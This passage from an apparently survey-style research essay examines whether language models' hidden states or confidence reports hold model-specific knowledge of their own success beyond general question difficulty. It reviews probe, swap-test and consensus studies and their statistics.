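Another possibility is that training didn't extract the private signal. Xiao and colleagues' standard training made one pass through each record, and the predictor trained on Llama 3.1 8B's full responses reached an AUROC of 0.857. With as many passes as were useful, the same kind of predictor reached 0.894, which is direct evidence that the standard training stopped early. The swap tests used this standard training, so both models may have learned mostly question difficulty, which is easier to learn, and stopped before any private signal could improve their predictions.

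A result from image models also suggests that a detector trained on answers marked right or wrong can miss useful information. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) studied models that draw a box around a named object in a picture. When one model was right and another wrong, a detector based on self-prediction identified the model at fault 63.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for a linear probe trained on 2,000 marked answers. But the lead is uncertain, because it was no longer clearly above zero when the researchers varied the training examples.

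Shared difficulty can also hide a signal that the training did extract. In the two-level test from the section on item response theory, only 31% of the pairs of right and wrong answers that AUROC compares have the same difficulty. If a private signal changes only the order within each level, it changes the overall AUROC by less than a third as much as the AUROC within levels. The own-model advantage of 0.013 in the table above would then correspond to about 0.04 among equally hard questions, which is still modest but easier to tell from noise. Scoring the predictors on the disagreement subset would remove most of this dilution, but Xiao and colleagues don't report those scores.

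A swap test also can't show whether a monitor has learned anything specific to its target. Suppose A's record shows a weakness in musical theatre. Both A and B can learn this from the record, so both will predict A better than a difficulty-only monitor would, and their scores will be equal. To detect this kind of knowledge, researchers would have to keep the predictor the same and swap the record, training one copy on A's record and another on the record of an equally strong model, then testing both on A.

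## Experiments that read the hidden states of the model and of its peers

The swap tests on correctness trained whole models as predictors, and that training may have ended too early to extract a private signal. A probe is more direct because it tests whether the hidden states contain information about success, even if the model doesn't use that information. Most of the probes below read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer.

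### What question-only probes pick up

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built about the simplest probe possible. They had six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answer questions from TriviaQA. For each model, they averaged the hidden states over the questions it got right, and separately over those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction w, and a new question's score is its position along that direction:

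score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Here h is the hidden state for the new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. For comparison, the researchers trained an assessor on the same marks, using embeddings of the question from an OpenAI model. They then tried both predictors on other kinds of question without retraining them. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| Test questions | Assessor | Self-probe |
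|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The assessor did slightly better on the kind of question it had trained on, and the self-probe did much better on most of the others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities that the question's text lacks. But they didn't try another model's hidden states, and the direction may track something any model could represent, such as how famous the subject is. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Darwin's and Einstein's had the highest scores. Every language model's training data contains more about Einstein than about a minor actor, so a measure of fame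 would carry over from trivia to questions about cities and people, and it could work about as well in a peer probe.

Question difficulty is easy to read from hidden states. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on the same hidden states predicted how hard people find a question (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model would succeed (0.40 to 0.64). *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with 0.88 for human difficulty ratings and 0.58 for difficulty estimated from language models' attempts, although the two figures come from different sets of questions. Success rates measured over a few attempts are noisy, which explains some of the difference.

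Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much of a self-probe's score comes from the question alone. They used sBERT, a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. A classifier trained on its embeddings of the questions predicted Llama-3-8B's correctness with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. They subtracted this score from the self-probe's score and treated the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

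They describe several patterns that such a classifier can exploit. A yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck than an open one. Some answer keys are incomplete, for example listing only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so the model is marked wrong on such questions even when its answer is true. Success can also depend on the subject of the question, as it did strongly on ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts. There the sBERT classifier scored 0.826 and the self-probe 0.888. When the test covered different subjects from the training data, the scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703, and the gap between them grew from 0.06 to 0.13. The self-probe's high score on the original dataset therefore depended heavily on recognizing subjects, but the model's hidden states also contributed information that remained useful on new subjects.

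This subtraction doesn't separate question difficulty from model-specific knowledge, because the sBERT classifier was trained on Llama's record and could learn Llama's weak subjects, as either model can in a swap test. The remainder is also ambiguous, because a small embedding model may miss public features, such as a person's obscurity, that a larger model would represent well. A fairer comparison needs an outside model that represents the question as well as the target does.

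### Self-probes against peer probes

Ashuach and colleagues made that comparison with three models of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model served as a target, and they used hidden states from its two peers to predict its success. They also included an embedding model with 8 billion parameters for comparison, and later added the larger Qwen-3-32B as both a target and a peer.

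The questions came from five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA tested recall of facts, because the models received no documents to consult. MATH and GSM1K tested mathematical reasoning, and the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working. Each model chose the most probable token at every step, so its answers did not vary randomly between attempts. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the hidden states at every fifth layer, always using the target model's marks as labels, and averaged the AUROCs over the layers.

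Across all questions, self-probes had no reliable advantage over peer probes. Only Gemma's self-probe beat the best peer probe, by about 0.02 on each factual dataset. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best peer source for predicting the other models, so its lead probably reflects a better representation of questions in general. For the other targets, the differences on factual questions ranged from +0.002 to −0.014, and no self-probe led on mathematics. Probes on the embedding model did slightly worse than self-probes on factual questions and about as well on mathematics.

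These results match the small own-model advantages in the text-based swap tests. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the models could still have private knowledge that these results don't reveal, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A peer probe could therefore rely on signs of the peer's own success.

### Results on the disagreement subset

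To remove this help, the researchers scored the same trained probes only on the disagreement subsets. These made up about a fifth of the data. For each pair of models, the subsets were smallest on GSM1K, with 142 to 216 questions, and largest on MATH, with more than 2,500. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best peer probe, first on all questions and then on the disagreement subset.

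| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017, then +0.023 | +0.018, then +0.034 | +0.021, then +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002, then +0.032 | 0.000, then +0.018 | −0.012, then +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005, then +0.016 | −0.010, then +0.015 | −0.007, then +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014, then 0.000 | −0.010, then +0.022 | −0.006, then +0.015 |

All the leads on TriviaQA and HotpotQA are statistically significant. On Mintaka, only Llama's lead is significant in this version, which includes Qwen-3-32B as a peer. With just the three smaller models, all nine factual comparisons were significant, and probes built from small neural networks gave the same pattern. Using each probe's best layer instead of the average raised the largest lead to 0.081.

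The paper's factual advantage of about 5% is a share of the distance between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect score. Working back from these shares gives an average AUROC of about 0.54 for the three smaller models' self-probes on the factual subsets and 0.52 for the best peer probes. Even these self-probes therefore do little better than guessing on the questions where the models differ.

The self-probe's lead also varies with depth. It is close to zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and grows towards the end. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is retrieving facts from its own memory, since early layers mostly represent the wording of the question and later ones the result of that retrieval.

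Self-probes had no such lead in mathematics. On MATH, they trailed the best peer probes by 0.004 to 0.011 on the disagreement subset, and the difference stayed near zero at every depth. On GSM1K, peer probes did better at most depths.

The researchers also tested which parts of a question a self-probe relies on. They kept only the names and nouns from each question and gave the target the words "This text discusses" followed by that list. New probes on the resulting hidden states predicted whether the target would answer the original question correctly. These probes retained 54% of the original probes' lead over guessing on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 76% on MATH, but none of it on GSM1K.

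Familiarity with the people and things in a question therefore explains much of what self-probes detect on factual questions. On MATH, the probes probably make similar use of terms such as "eigenvalue", which indicate an advanced topic. The test doesn't show whether the familiarity is private to the target, because a name could activate facts the target itself has learned or just indicate that the subject is obscure. Ashuach and colleagues also report these figures only for the target's hidden states and only over all questions.

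### A handicap for the peer probe

The disagreement subset removes the advantage that peer probes get when both models succeed on the same questions, but it also puts those probes at a disadvantage. The peer probe was trained on all questions, where signs of the peer's success usually meant that the target would succeed too. In the disagreement subset, exactly one of the two models is right on each question, so the same signs indicate that the target is wrong.

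Suppose that models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 40, both are wrong on 40, only A is right on 10, and only B is right on 10, so they agree on 80%. B's hidden state contains a yes-or-no sign of whether B will succeed, and the sign is correct 60% of the time. A's hidden state may or may not contain an equally good sign about A. Neither contains anything else of use. The AUROCs for predicting A are:

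| Probe | All questions | Disagreement subset |
|---|---|---|
| Self-probe, if A's hidden state contains a sign | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Self-probe, if it contains none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Peer probe on B's hidden state | 0.56 | 0.40 |

If both models have a sign, the self-probe's lead grows from 0.04 to 0.20 when the test is restricted to disagreements. Only half of that 0.20 comes from the self-probe doing better than guessing. The other half comes from the peer probe doing 0.10 worse than guessing.

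If A's hidden state contains no sign, the self-probe still leads by 0.10 on the subset, although it is only guessing. With B as the target, the lead is also 0.10, because B's self-probe scores 0.60 and the peer probe on A scores 0.50. A lead for every target therefore doesn't show that every model has private knowledge. In this example, the lead appears only if at least one model has some, so the factual result is still evidence of private information. However, the size of the lead can overstate how much there is.

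Ashuach and colleagues note a version of this problem in their method. They didn't train probes on the disagreement subset because a peer probe could then learn to reverse the peer's signal. But they still scored probes on that subset, where the peer's signal is reversed, and a probe trained on all questions can't adjust to the reversal.

They also discuss a shift in the kind of question as a possible explanation. Questions on which models disagree tend to be near the limit of what the models know, and the hidden states they produce might differ in a way that favors self-probes. The researchers reply that extra difficulty should harm both kinds of probe equally, whereas peer probes got much worse and self-probes kept a consistent lead. This reasonably answers that explanation, but it doesn't rule out the reversed signal, which would also make peer probes lose more than self-probes. The growth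 with depth fits both accounts too, because a peer's later layers should also reveal more about the peer's own success.

It is hard to say how much the reversal inflates the actual results. The best peer probes average about 0.52 on the factual subsets, so they weren't misled as badly as in the example. The reversal may have lowered their scores, and learning the target's weak subjects from its record may have raised them again. A probe on the hidden states of a third model, Qwen, could settle the matter by predicting Llama's success on the questions where Llama and Gemma disagree, since Qwen's own result would sometimes match Llama's and sometimes Gemma's. If Llama's self-probe still did better, the reversal couldn't explain its lead.

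The same flaw makes the mathematical result more convincing, because any bias in the test would favor self-probes, and they still showed no advantage. The most likely explanation is that success in mathematics depends on features of the problem that any of these models can represent. However, the probes read the hidden state before the model began working on the problem, so signs of trouble found only in the model's own hidden states could still appear later.

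On MATH, the reported shares imply AUROCs on the disagreement subset of roughly 0.4 for probes predicting Llama and 0.65 for probes predicting Gemma, whether the hidden states came from the target model or a peer. The probes therefore tended to rank Llama's wrong answers above its right ones. Question difficulty may still affect this ranking, since it doesn't fully cancel out when questions differ in discrimination and the models differ in ability.

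### Comparing two answers to the same question

A more complete way to control for question difficulty is to ask one model the same question several times and compare a correct answer with an incorrect one. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles that gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

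In the first experiment, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, while the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens reached 0.515. Much of that lead disappeared when Kirin added question difficulty to the comparison. On 1,164 new puzzles, token probabilities combined with six facts about the puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof, reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, and the 95% interval for this improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

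The probe scored the correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same puzzle in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval, 64% to 83%). The baseline of token probabilities and puzzle facts did so in 52%. Since both answers in a pair were to the same puzzle, the probe was detecting something besides difficulty.

This signal was also visible in the text, where a simple classifier that counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs. Kirin found that incorrect answers usually reached their conclusion sooner. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe succeeded in 76% of those where the incorrect answer finished first and in 52% of the others, so it may mostly have been detecting that the model was reaching its conclusion quickly. Results elsewhere were compatible with guessing, at 53% on GSM8K and 57% on a related version of the model.

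This kind of comparison holds fixed both the question's difficulty and the model's knowledge of the subject, because both answers come from the same model. Its hidden state before the first token of the answer is identical in the two runs, so any question-only probe would score 0.5. The 74% therefore measures how well a probe can tell a lucky attempt from an unlucky one. That is useful for deciding whether to trust a particular answer, but it isn't evidence that the hidden states contain information about which questions this model can answer and an equally strong one can't.

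Researchers can also hold the problem fixed and change its context. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems with either a correct or an incorrect result filled in for an earlier step. A probe distinguished the two versions with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model tested. But among problems with an incorrect step, the probe's score was nearly useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The researchers had trained the probe to detect the inserted error, so one trained on final answers might have done better. Still, the result shows that a model can clearly represent an error in its input without that representation indicating whether the model will fail.

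### What hidden states add to visible information

A developer deciding whether to read a model's hidden states needs to know how much they would improve a monitor that already uses everything else. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions. Their baseline combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and signs of uncertainty such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They trained a separate classifier on each kind and another to combine the scores, then added a score from the hidden states and measured the change in AUROC.

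One task asked the models to name entries in public catalogs of attack techniques and software weaknesses. A response counted as an error if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. For Qwen, the hidden states alone scored 0.944, but the baseline scored 0.989, and adding the hidden states to it raised the score by less than 0.002. A different way of reading the hidden states increased the gain to 0.004, which was also the gain for Llama.

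On multiple-choice questions, adding the hidden states raised the baseline from 0.820 to 0.849 for Qwen and from 0.747 to 0.806 for Llama. That baseline included only the option the model selected, but Llama often explained its choice. When the baseline also included the full response, Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, while Qwen's stayed at about 0.028. About a third of Llama's original gain therefore came from information that was also in the text of its response.

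The remaining gain doesn't necessarily come from information that only the target model has. The baseline represented the question by counting words and short strings of letters, a crude way to estimate difficulty, and it didn't include other models' results. The hidden states came from the point where the model gave its answer letter, so they could contain both a better estimate of difficulty and signs of how strongly the model preferred that option. Adding to the baseline the hidden states of a peer that had read the same question and answer would show how much of the gain depends on access to the target model.

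Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, included question category in the baseline as a coarse measure of difficulty. The study's 784 questions fell into three categories: well-known facts from before the models' training data ended, obscure facts from the same period, and later events. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62%, 33% and 19.5% of them correctly, so category alone helped predict correctness. A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline built from the question's text, subject and category. Within the obscure category, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the baseline. Both differences were within the noise.

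The hidden states were more useful for predicting what the model would do when it didn't have the right answer. On questions that the model refused or got wrong, the probe was better than the question's text at predicting a refusal, by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. This fits the swap tests, in which models had a larger advantage at predicting their own behavior than their correctness. The network itself determines whether it refuses, whereas correctness also depends on a fact about the world that the network may not contain.

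Llama 3.2 3B was an exception on correctness. On two other sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, its probe beat the baselines by 25 and 21 points. On PopQA, the lead was only about 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama kept most of its lead when Kazei left out refusals, and about 81% of it when the probe moved to a different dataset. Kazei points to a stage in the training of Llama 3 models that taught them to refuse questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly, which might make a model's knowledge easier to read from its hidden states.

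Kazei measured that lead against the text of the question, not against another model's hidden states. In Ashuach and colleagues' tests on all questions, the related Llama-3.1-8B had no lead over peer probes on any of the three factual datasets. Llama 3.2 3B's lead may come from representing something public, such as how widely known a fact is, more clearly than Qwen does. If so, probes on Llama's hidden states, trained separately on each model's record, should predict Qwen's successes about as well as Llama's. If the lead comes from private knowledge, they should predict Llama's successes clearly better.

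## Whether a model's own confidence says more than other models' consensus

Reading a model's hidden states requires access to the network, but anyone who can use the model can ask it whether it knows an answer. The reply is useful to an external monitor if it reflects the model's particular gaps as well as how hard the question is for models in general. If it mostly reflects general difficulty, the monitor loses little by not asking, because other models could supply the same information.

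A model's confidence is related to how difficult a question is for other models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave eight open models two sets of competition mathematics problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. They measured each problem's difficulty for a given model by how many of the other seven failed it. Four of the models also answered seven reworded versions of each problem. The more a model's answers varied between versions, the more of the other models tended to fail the problem, with average rank correlations of 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on E2H-AMC. The correlations were still 0.42 and 0.55 on problems the model got right.

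Models' reports about a problem were less informative. Their ratings of how difficult it would be for a strong AI model correlated with other models' failures at 0.47 and 0.39, and their stated chances of success correlated at 0.39 and 0.29. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models estimated how hard exam questions were for students, and these estimates predicted the models' own errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

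### Yes-or-no answers from 20 models

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tests whether models' reports contain anything beyond how difficult a question is for models in general. Moran and Whiting define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to assess its own capabilities on each question, in a way specific to that model and without attempting the question. They asked 20 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question correctly, and recorded a yes or no before the model attempted it.

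The questions came from six benchmarks, with 421 to 1,000 from each. In SQuAD, a model normally finds the answer in a Wikipedia passage, but Moran and Whiting withheld the passages to test recall. The others were MMLU-Pro, LegalBench (legal reasoning), MATH, Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and SciCode (scientific programming).

Comparing yes-or-no answers is difficult because some models answer yes far more often than others. Suppose two models rank questions identically by difficulty, but one answers yes on the easiest 80% and the other only on the easiest 20%. The ordinary correlation between their answers is 0.25. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a continuous confidence score and answers yes when the score passes that model's own threshold. It uses the counts of the four possible answer pairs (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no) to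 estimate how closely the underlying scores agree. In the example it gives 1, because the model that answers yes less often never does so where the other answers no.

Moran and Whiting estimated the correlation in confidence between every pair of models and extracted the main factors. On SQuAD, a single factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models seemed to place questions on much the same scale of difficulty and differ mainly in where they switched from yes to no. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, which had three or four effective factors. The method failed on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, where the estimated correlations were inconsistent with one another, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

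Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, which describes an earlier stage of the same project with 19 models, examines what remained on SQuAD. A second factor explained 30% of the variation. However, a second factor still explained about 25% after the researchers shuffled each model's yes and no answers among the questions, which destroys any real agreement. That 25% probably came mostly from models that say yes, or no, to nearly everything and so provide little information about how they rank questions.

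The researchers also tried to reproduce the shared scale inside Mistral-7B, a model outside the original group. They added a fixed direction to its hidden states that made it more or less likely to say yes. By changing only the strength of this addition, they matched each of the 19 models' answers on roughly 80% of questions. That match rate is weak evidence on its own, because a program that always says yes would also match 80% of the answers of a model that says yes 80% of the time.

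### Whether the more confident model succeeds

A large shared factor doesn't rule out smaller differences that reflect each model's own knowledge. To look for them, Moran and Whiting took every pair of models and asked whether the more confident one was also the one that succeeded. For models A and B, they calculated two numbers on each question:

confidence difference = (1 if A says yes, otherwise 0) − (1 if B says yes, otherwise 0)

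performance difference = (1 if A is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if B is right, otherwise 0)

They then measured pairwise calibration, which is how well the two differences agree across questions, using Kendall's τ (tau), a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. As in the disagreement subset, shared difficulty cancels, so a positive τ requires some information about how the two models differ.

The mean τ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. These values are small partly because two models rarely differ. Suppose they differ in confidence on 20% of questions and in performance on 20%, and these sets overlap only by chance. Even if the more confident model succeeded on every question where they differ in both, τ would be only 0.19. A τ of 0.037 would then mean that the more confident model succeeded on about 60% of those questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

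Two further checks suggest that even this small signal isn't self-knowledge. In one, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model while keeping each confidence answer with its own result. Each model's confidence still predicted its own success exactly as well as before, but the shuffling removed the question difficulty that the models had in common. The shuffled data had a much higher τ than the real data on every benchmark except MATH. Most of what a model's confidence reveals about its own success can therefore also be learned from other models' confidence.

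The other check controlled for overall ability. A model that fails every question and always predicts failure would have a high τ when paired with a capable, confident model, even though its predictions contain no information about particular questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, τ fell to about zero on SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, and they report that the signal disappeared on every other benchmark except MATH. The disappearance matches what item response theory predicts for monitors that track only difficulty and overall ability.

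On MATH, the mean τ was 0.072, and it was about as high for models of similar accuracy. Almost all of the signal came from pairs in which only one model had special training in step-by-step reasoning. The median τ in those pairs was 0.129, while pairs of models of the same type showed no significant signal. Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that the reasoning models often solved the problem when asked whether they could. They then built a simple detector for such responses, which looked for equations, numbered steps and phrases that announce a solution.

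Confidence based on an attempt can still be useful to an operator. But it takes about as much compute as running the target, and a monitor that reads the answer could use the same attempt. It also doesn't show that the model knew its limits in advance. Comparing two reasoning models with each other may show no signal because a model that reaches a wrong solution will usually still express confidence in it.

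### Confidence on contested questions

Even the difficulty that models agree on matches their actual results poorly on contested questions. Moran and Whiting scored each SQuAD question on the main factor in the models' confidence and on the main factor in their performance. The correlation between the two scores was 0.591 across all questions, but 0.230 on contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of models said yes and between 10% and 90% were right.

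| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| SciCode | 0.277 | 0.149 |
| MATH | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| LegalBench | 0.038 | −0.028 |

Some of this drop is a statistical effect of removing the easiest and hardest questions. If the filter halved the spread of one of the two SQuAD scores and the underlying relationship stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.591 to about 0.34. The rest of the drop suggests models recognize very easy and nearly impossible questions but are much worse at ordering those in between.

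Moran and Whiting think the models rely on surface cues such as a question's length and vocabulary. Difficulty ratings based on such cues can be wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added an irrelevant passage to 60 graduate-level economics problems and gave both versions to 38 models. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet the models on average rated the altered problems as easier. Consensus would not have helped here, because 37 of the 38 models became less accurate.

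### Own confidence against the consensus

For a more direct comparison, Moran and Whiting picked a typical model on each benchmark (two on SQuAD) and asked it about its confidence 20 times per question, with random variation between replies. Its own confidence score was the share of yes answers. The consensus score was the average of all the models' single yes-or-no answers to the same question. They tested how well each score predicted whether the chosen model would answer correctly. The table gives AUROCs for both scores and for a simple classifier, discussed below.

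| Benchmark and target | Own confidence | Consensus | Classifier reading the question and the target's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
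| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The consensus outperformed the target's own confidence in six of the seven cases and practically tied with it in the other, with an average score of 0.684 against 0.620. It used no answer key and almost no information about the target, whose own reply was only one of those averaged. Averaging probably helps because it cancels out the quirks of individual models. To predict whether GPT-4o will solve a mathematics problem, an operator would therefore do better to ask a range of models whether they could solve it than to ask GPT-4o repeatedly.

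The classifier reads the question and the text the target writes before answering yes or no. Trained on the target's marked answers, it uses only crude features, such as the number of hedging words and the length of the text. It beat the target's own confidence in four cases, including both LegalBench and MMLU-Pro, where it also beat the consensus. The target generally deliberated longer before wrong answers. Its text therefore contains useful information that its final yes or no leaves out, although the classifier may be using much of that information to estimate difficulty.

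These AUROCs can't show whether the target's confidence would add anything to the consensus, because a weaker predictor can still improve a stronger one if it is right about different questions. The pairwise test comes closer to answering this, but it used a single yes or no from each model, so it counted a model that was 55% sure as equally confident as one that was 99% sure. When a model says yes to nearly everything, its answers show almost nothing about where it is weak.

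Moran and Whiting chose yes-or-no answers because different developers' models use numerical scales differently, which would distort comparisons between them. However, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work by Dai in which changing the confidence scale changed how well models' reports separated right answers from wrong ones. So the pairwise result is good evidence against a large private signal in yes-or-no reports, but a finer scale might reveal a small one.

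Psychologists had already made a similar comparison with people. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) gave general-knowledge questions to 168 students. The students ranked the questions they had failed by how likely they felt they were to recognize the answer, then took a further test, usually multiple choice. The correlation with their results was 0.28 for a student's own ranking, 0.12 for other people's average feeling of knowing, and 0.38 for base-rate difficulty, meaning how many other people had recalled the answer. Among questions of similar difficulty, however, students' own rankings predicted results better, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.08 for base-rate difficulty. Their rankings therefore contained information specific to each student, even though base-rate difficulty was the better predictor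 overall. Schneider and Laurion, by contrast, found that people's confidence in their memory of a radio news program generally predicted their answers better than item difficulty did. In the 1986 study, students' own feelings were more accurate than other people's average feelings, whereas the confidence of the language models above was usually less accurate than the consensus.

### Repeated answers against peers' agreement

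A model can also reveal its confidence without being asked for it, by how consistently it answers the same question. Ali compared this measure, called self-consistency, with agreement between models, using the same 500 MMLU questions as before. The self-consistency score was the share of 100 answers that matched the most frequent one. The peer score was the share of two other models that gave the same answer as the target. Ali chose the largest available models from other families as peers, which for Qwen2.5-7B were Mistral-Small-22B and Gemma-2-9B. The AUROCs for predicting whether the target's answer was correct were:

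| Target | 100 of its own answers | Two peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.653 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.699 | 0.820 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.677 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.759 | 0.813 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.809 | 0.801 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, asking the two peers took about 1/22 of the compute needed for 100 repeated answers. The peers gave no advantage for Phi-3-mini, whose own answers were already the most informative of the five. The choice of peers also mattered. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score across all possible pairs was 0.671, which was not significantly better than self-consistency. Only 16% of pairs were significantly better than self-consistency.

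Peer scores have an advantage over consensus confidence here because they depend on the target's answer. If a model repeats the same mistake 100 times, self-consistency gives it a perfect score, but two peers that answer correctly would reveal the mistake. Ali's result therefore reflects the peers' ability to grade answers as well as shared difficulty, which may be why large peers did better than typical ones.

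Confident mistakes of this kind are common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question from a range of models and prompts. In one set of results on GPQA Diamond, self-consistency was high in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Ding also found that models from different companies shared confident errors more often than chance would predict, so checking against other models will also miss some of them.

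A model's own consistency and its disagreement with other models can work together as evidence. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. They measured how much more a model's answers resembled one another than they resembled other models' answers. A score that combined this gap with self-consistency ranked answers better than self-consistency alone. The gap was especially useful for catching errors that the model repeated.

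### Training models to report what they know

Poor self-reports may result from how developers train models rather than from a fixed limit. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) developed a method called ESMA to improve them. A model answers a trivia question and, in a separate session, says whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and one for a self-report that matches the result. ESMA makes many copies of the model with small random changes to their weights, scores each copy, and moves the original's weights towards those of the better copies. Without the point for correct answers, a model could earn full marks by getting every question wrong and always saying it doesn't know the answer.

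Park and colleagues needed a measure that doesn't reward a model just for saying yes a lot. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, answered 92.7% of the questions correctly and said yes to 96.3%. Its self-reports matched its results 90.7% of the time, which is worse than if it had said yes every time. They used this measure instead:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers with a yes) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers with a yes)

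Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model outputs "yes" equally often whether it is right or wrong, d′ is 0.

Training raised d′ in all five small models. Qwen2.5 3B went from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), neither of which had the training. When Park and colleagues used the probability of "yes" as a continuous score, the trained Qwen models reached AUROCs of about 0.75. The improvement carried over to other datasets and languages, and to a format in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. In that format, Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or decline matched its actual result on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

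However, d′ corrects for a habit of saying yes but not for question difficulty. In the two-level test from the section on item response theory, a model that says yes to every easy question and no to every hard one would say yes on 75% of its right answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones. Its d′ would be 1.82, well above any value Park and colleagues report, even though it used no knowledge specific to itself. ESMA could therefore have taught models to recognize hard trivia questions. Park and colleagues didn't compare the trained self-reports with other models' consensus. In the swap tests described earlier, training on a record of correctness gave models little or no advantage in predicting themselves.

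Their experiment with invented facts is harder to explain by question difficulty. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, which raised its accuracy on the set from about 1% to 52%. They then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia questions. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, equivalent to an AUROC of roughly 0.68 if the confidence scores are normally distributed. Knowing which facts are generally obscure wouldn't reveal which invented facts this model had learned.

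The model might have been recognizing questions from its lessons instead of checking whether it could recall the answers. The difference matters little for a monitor, because either ability would provide information that models without the same lessons couldn't. The result comes from one small model and an unusually clean division between taught and untaught facts. Real gaps in training data are less clear, and models trained on similar text will share many of them.

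## What model routers show about predicting model-specific success

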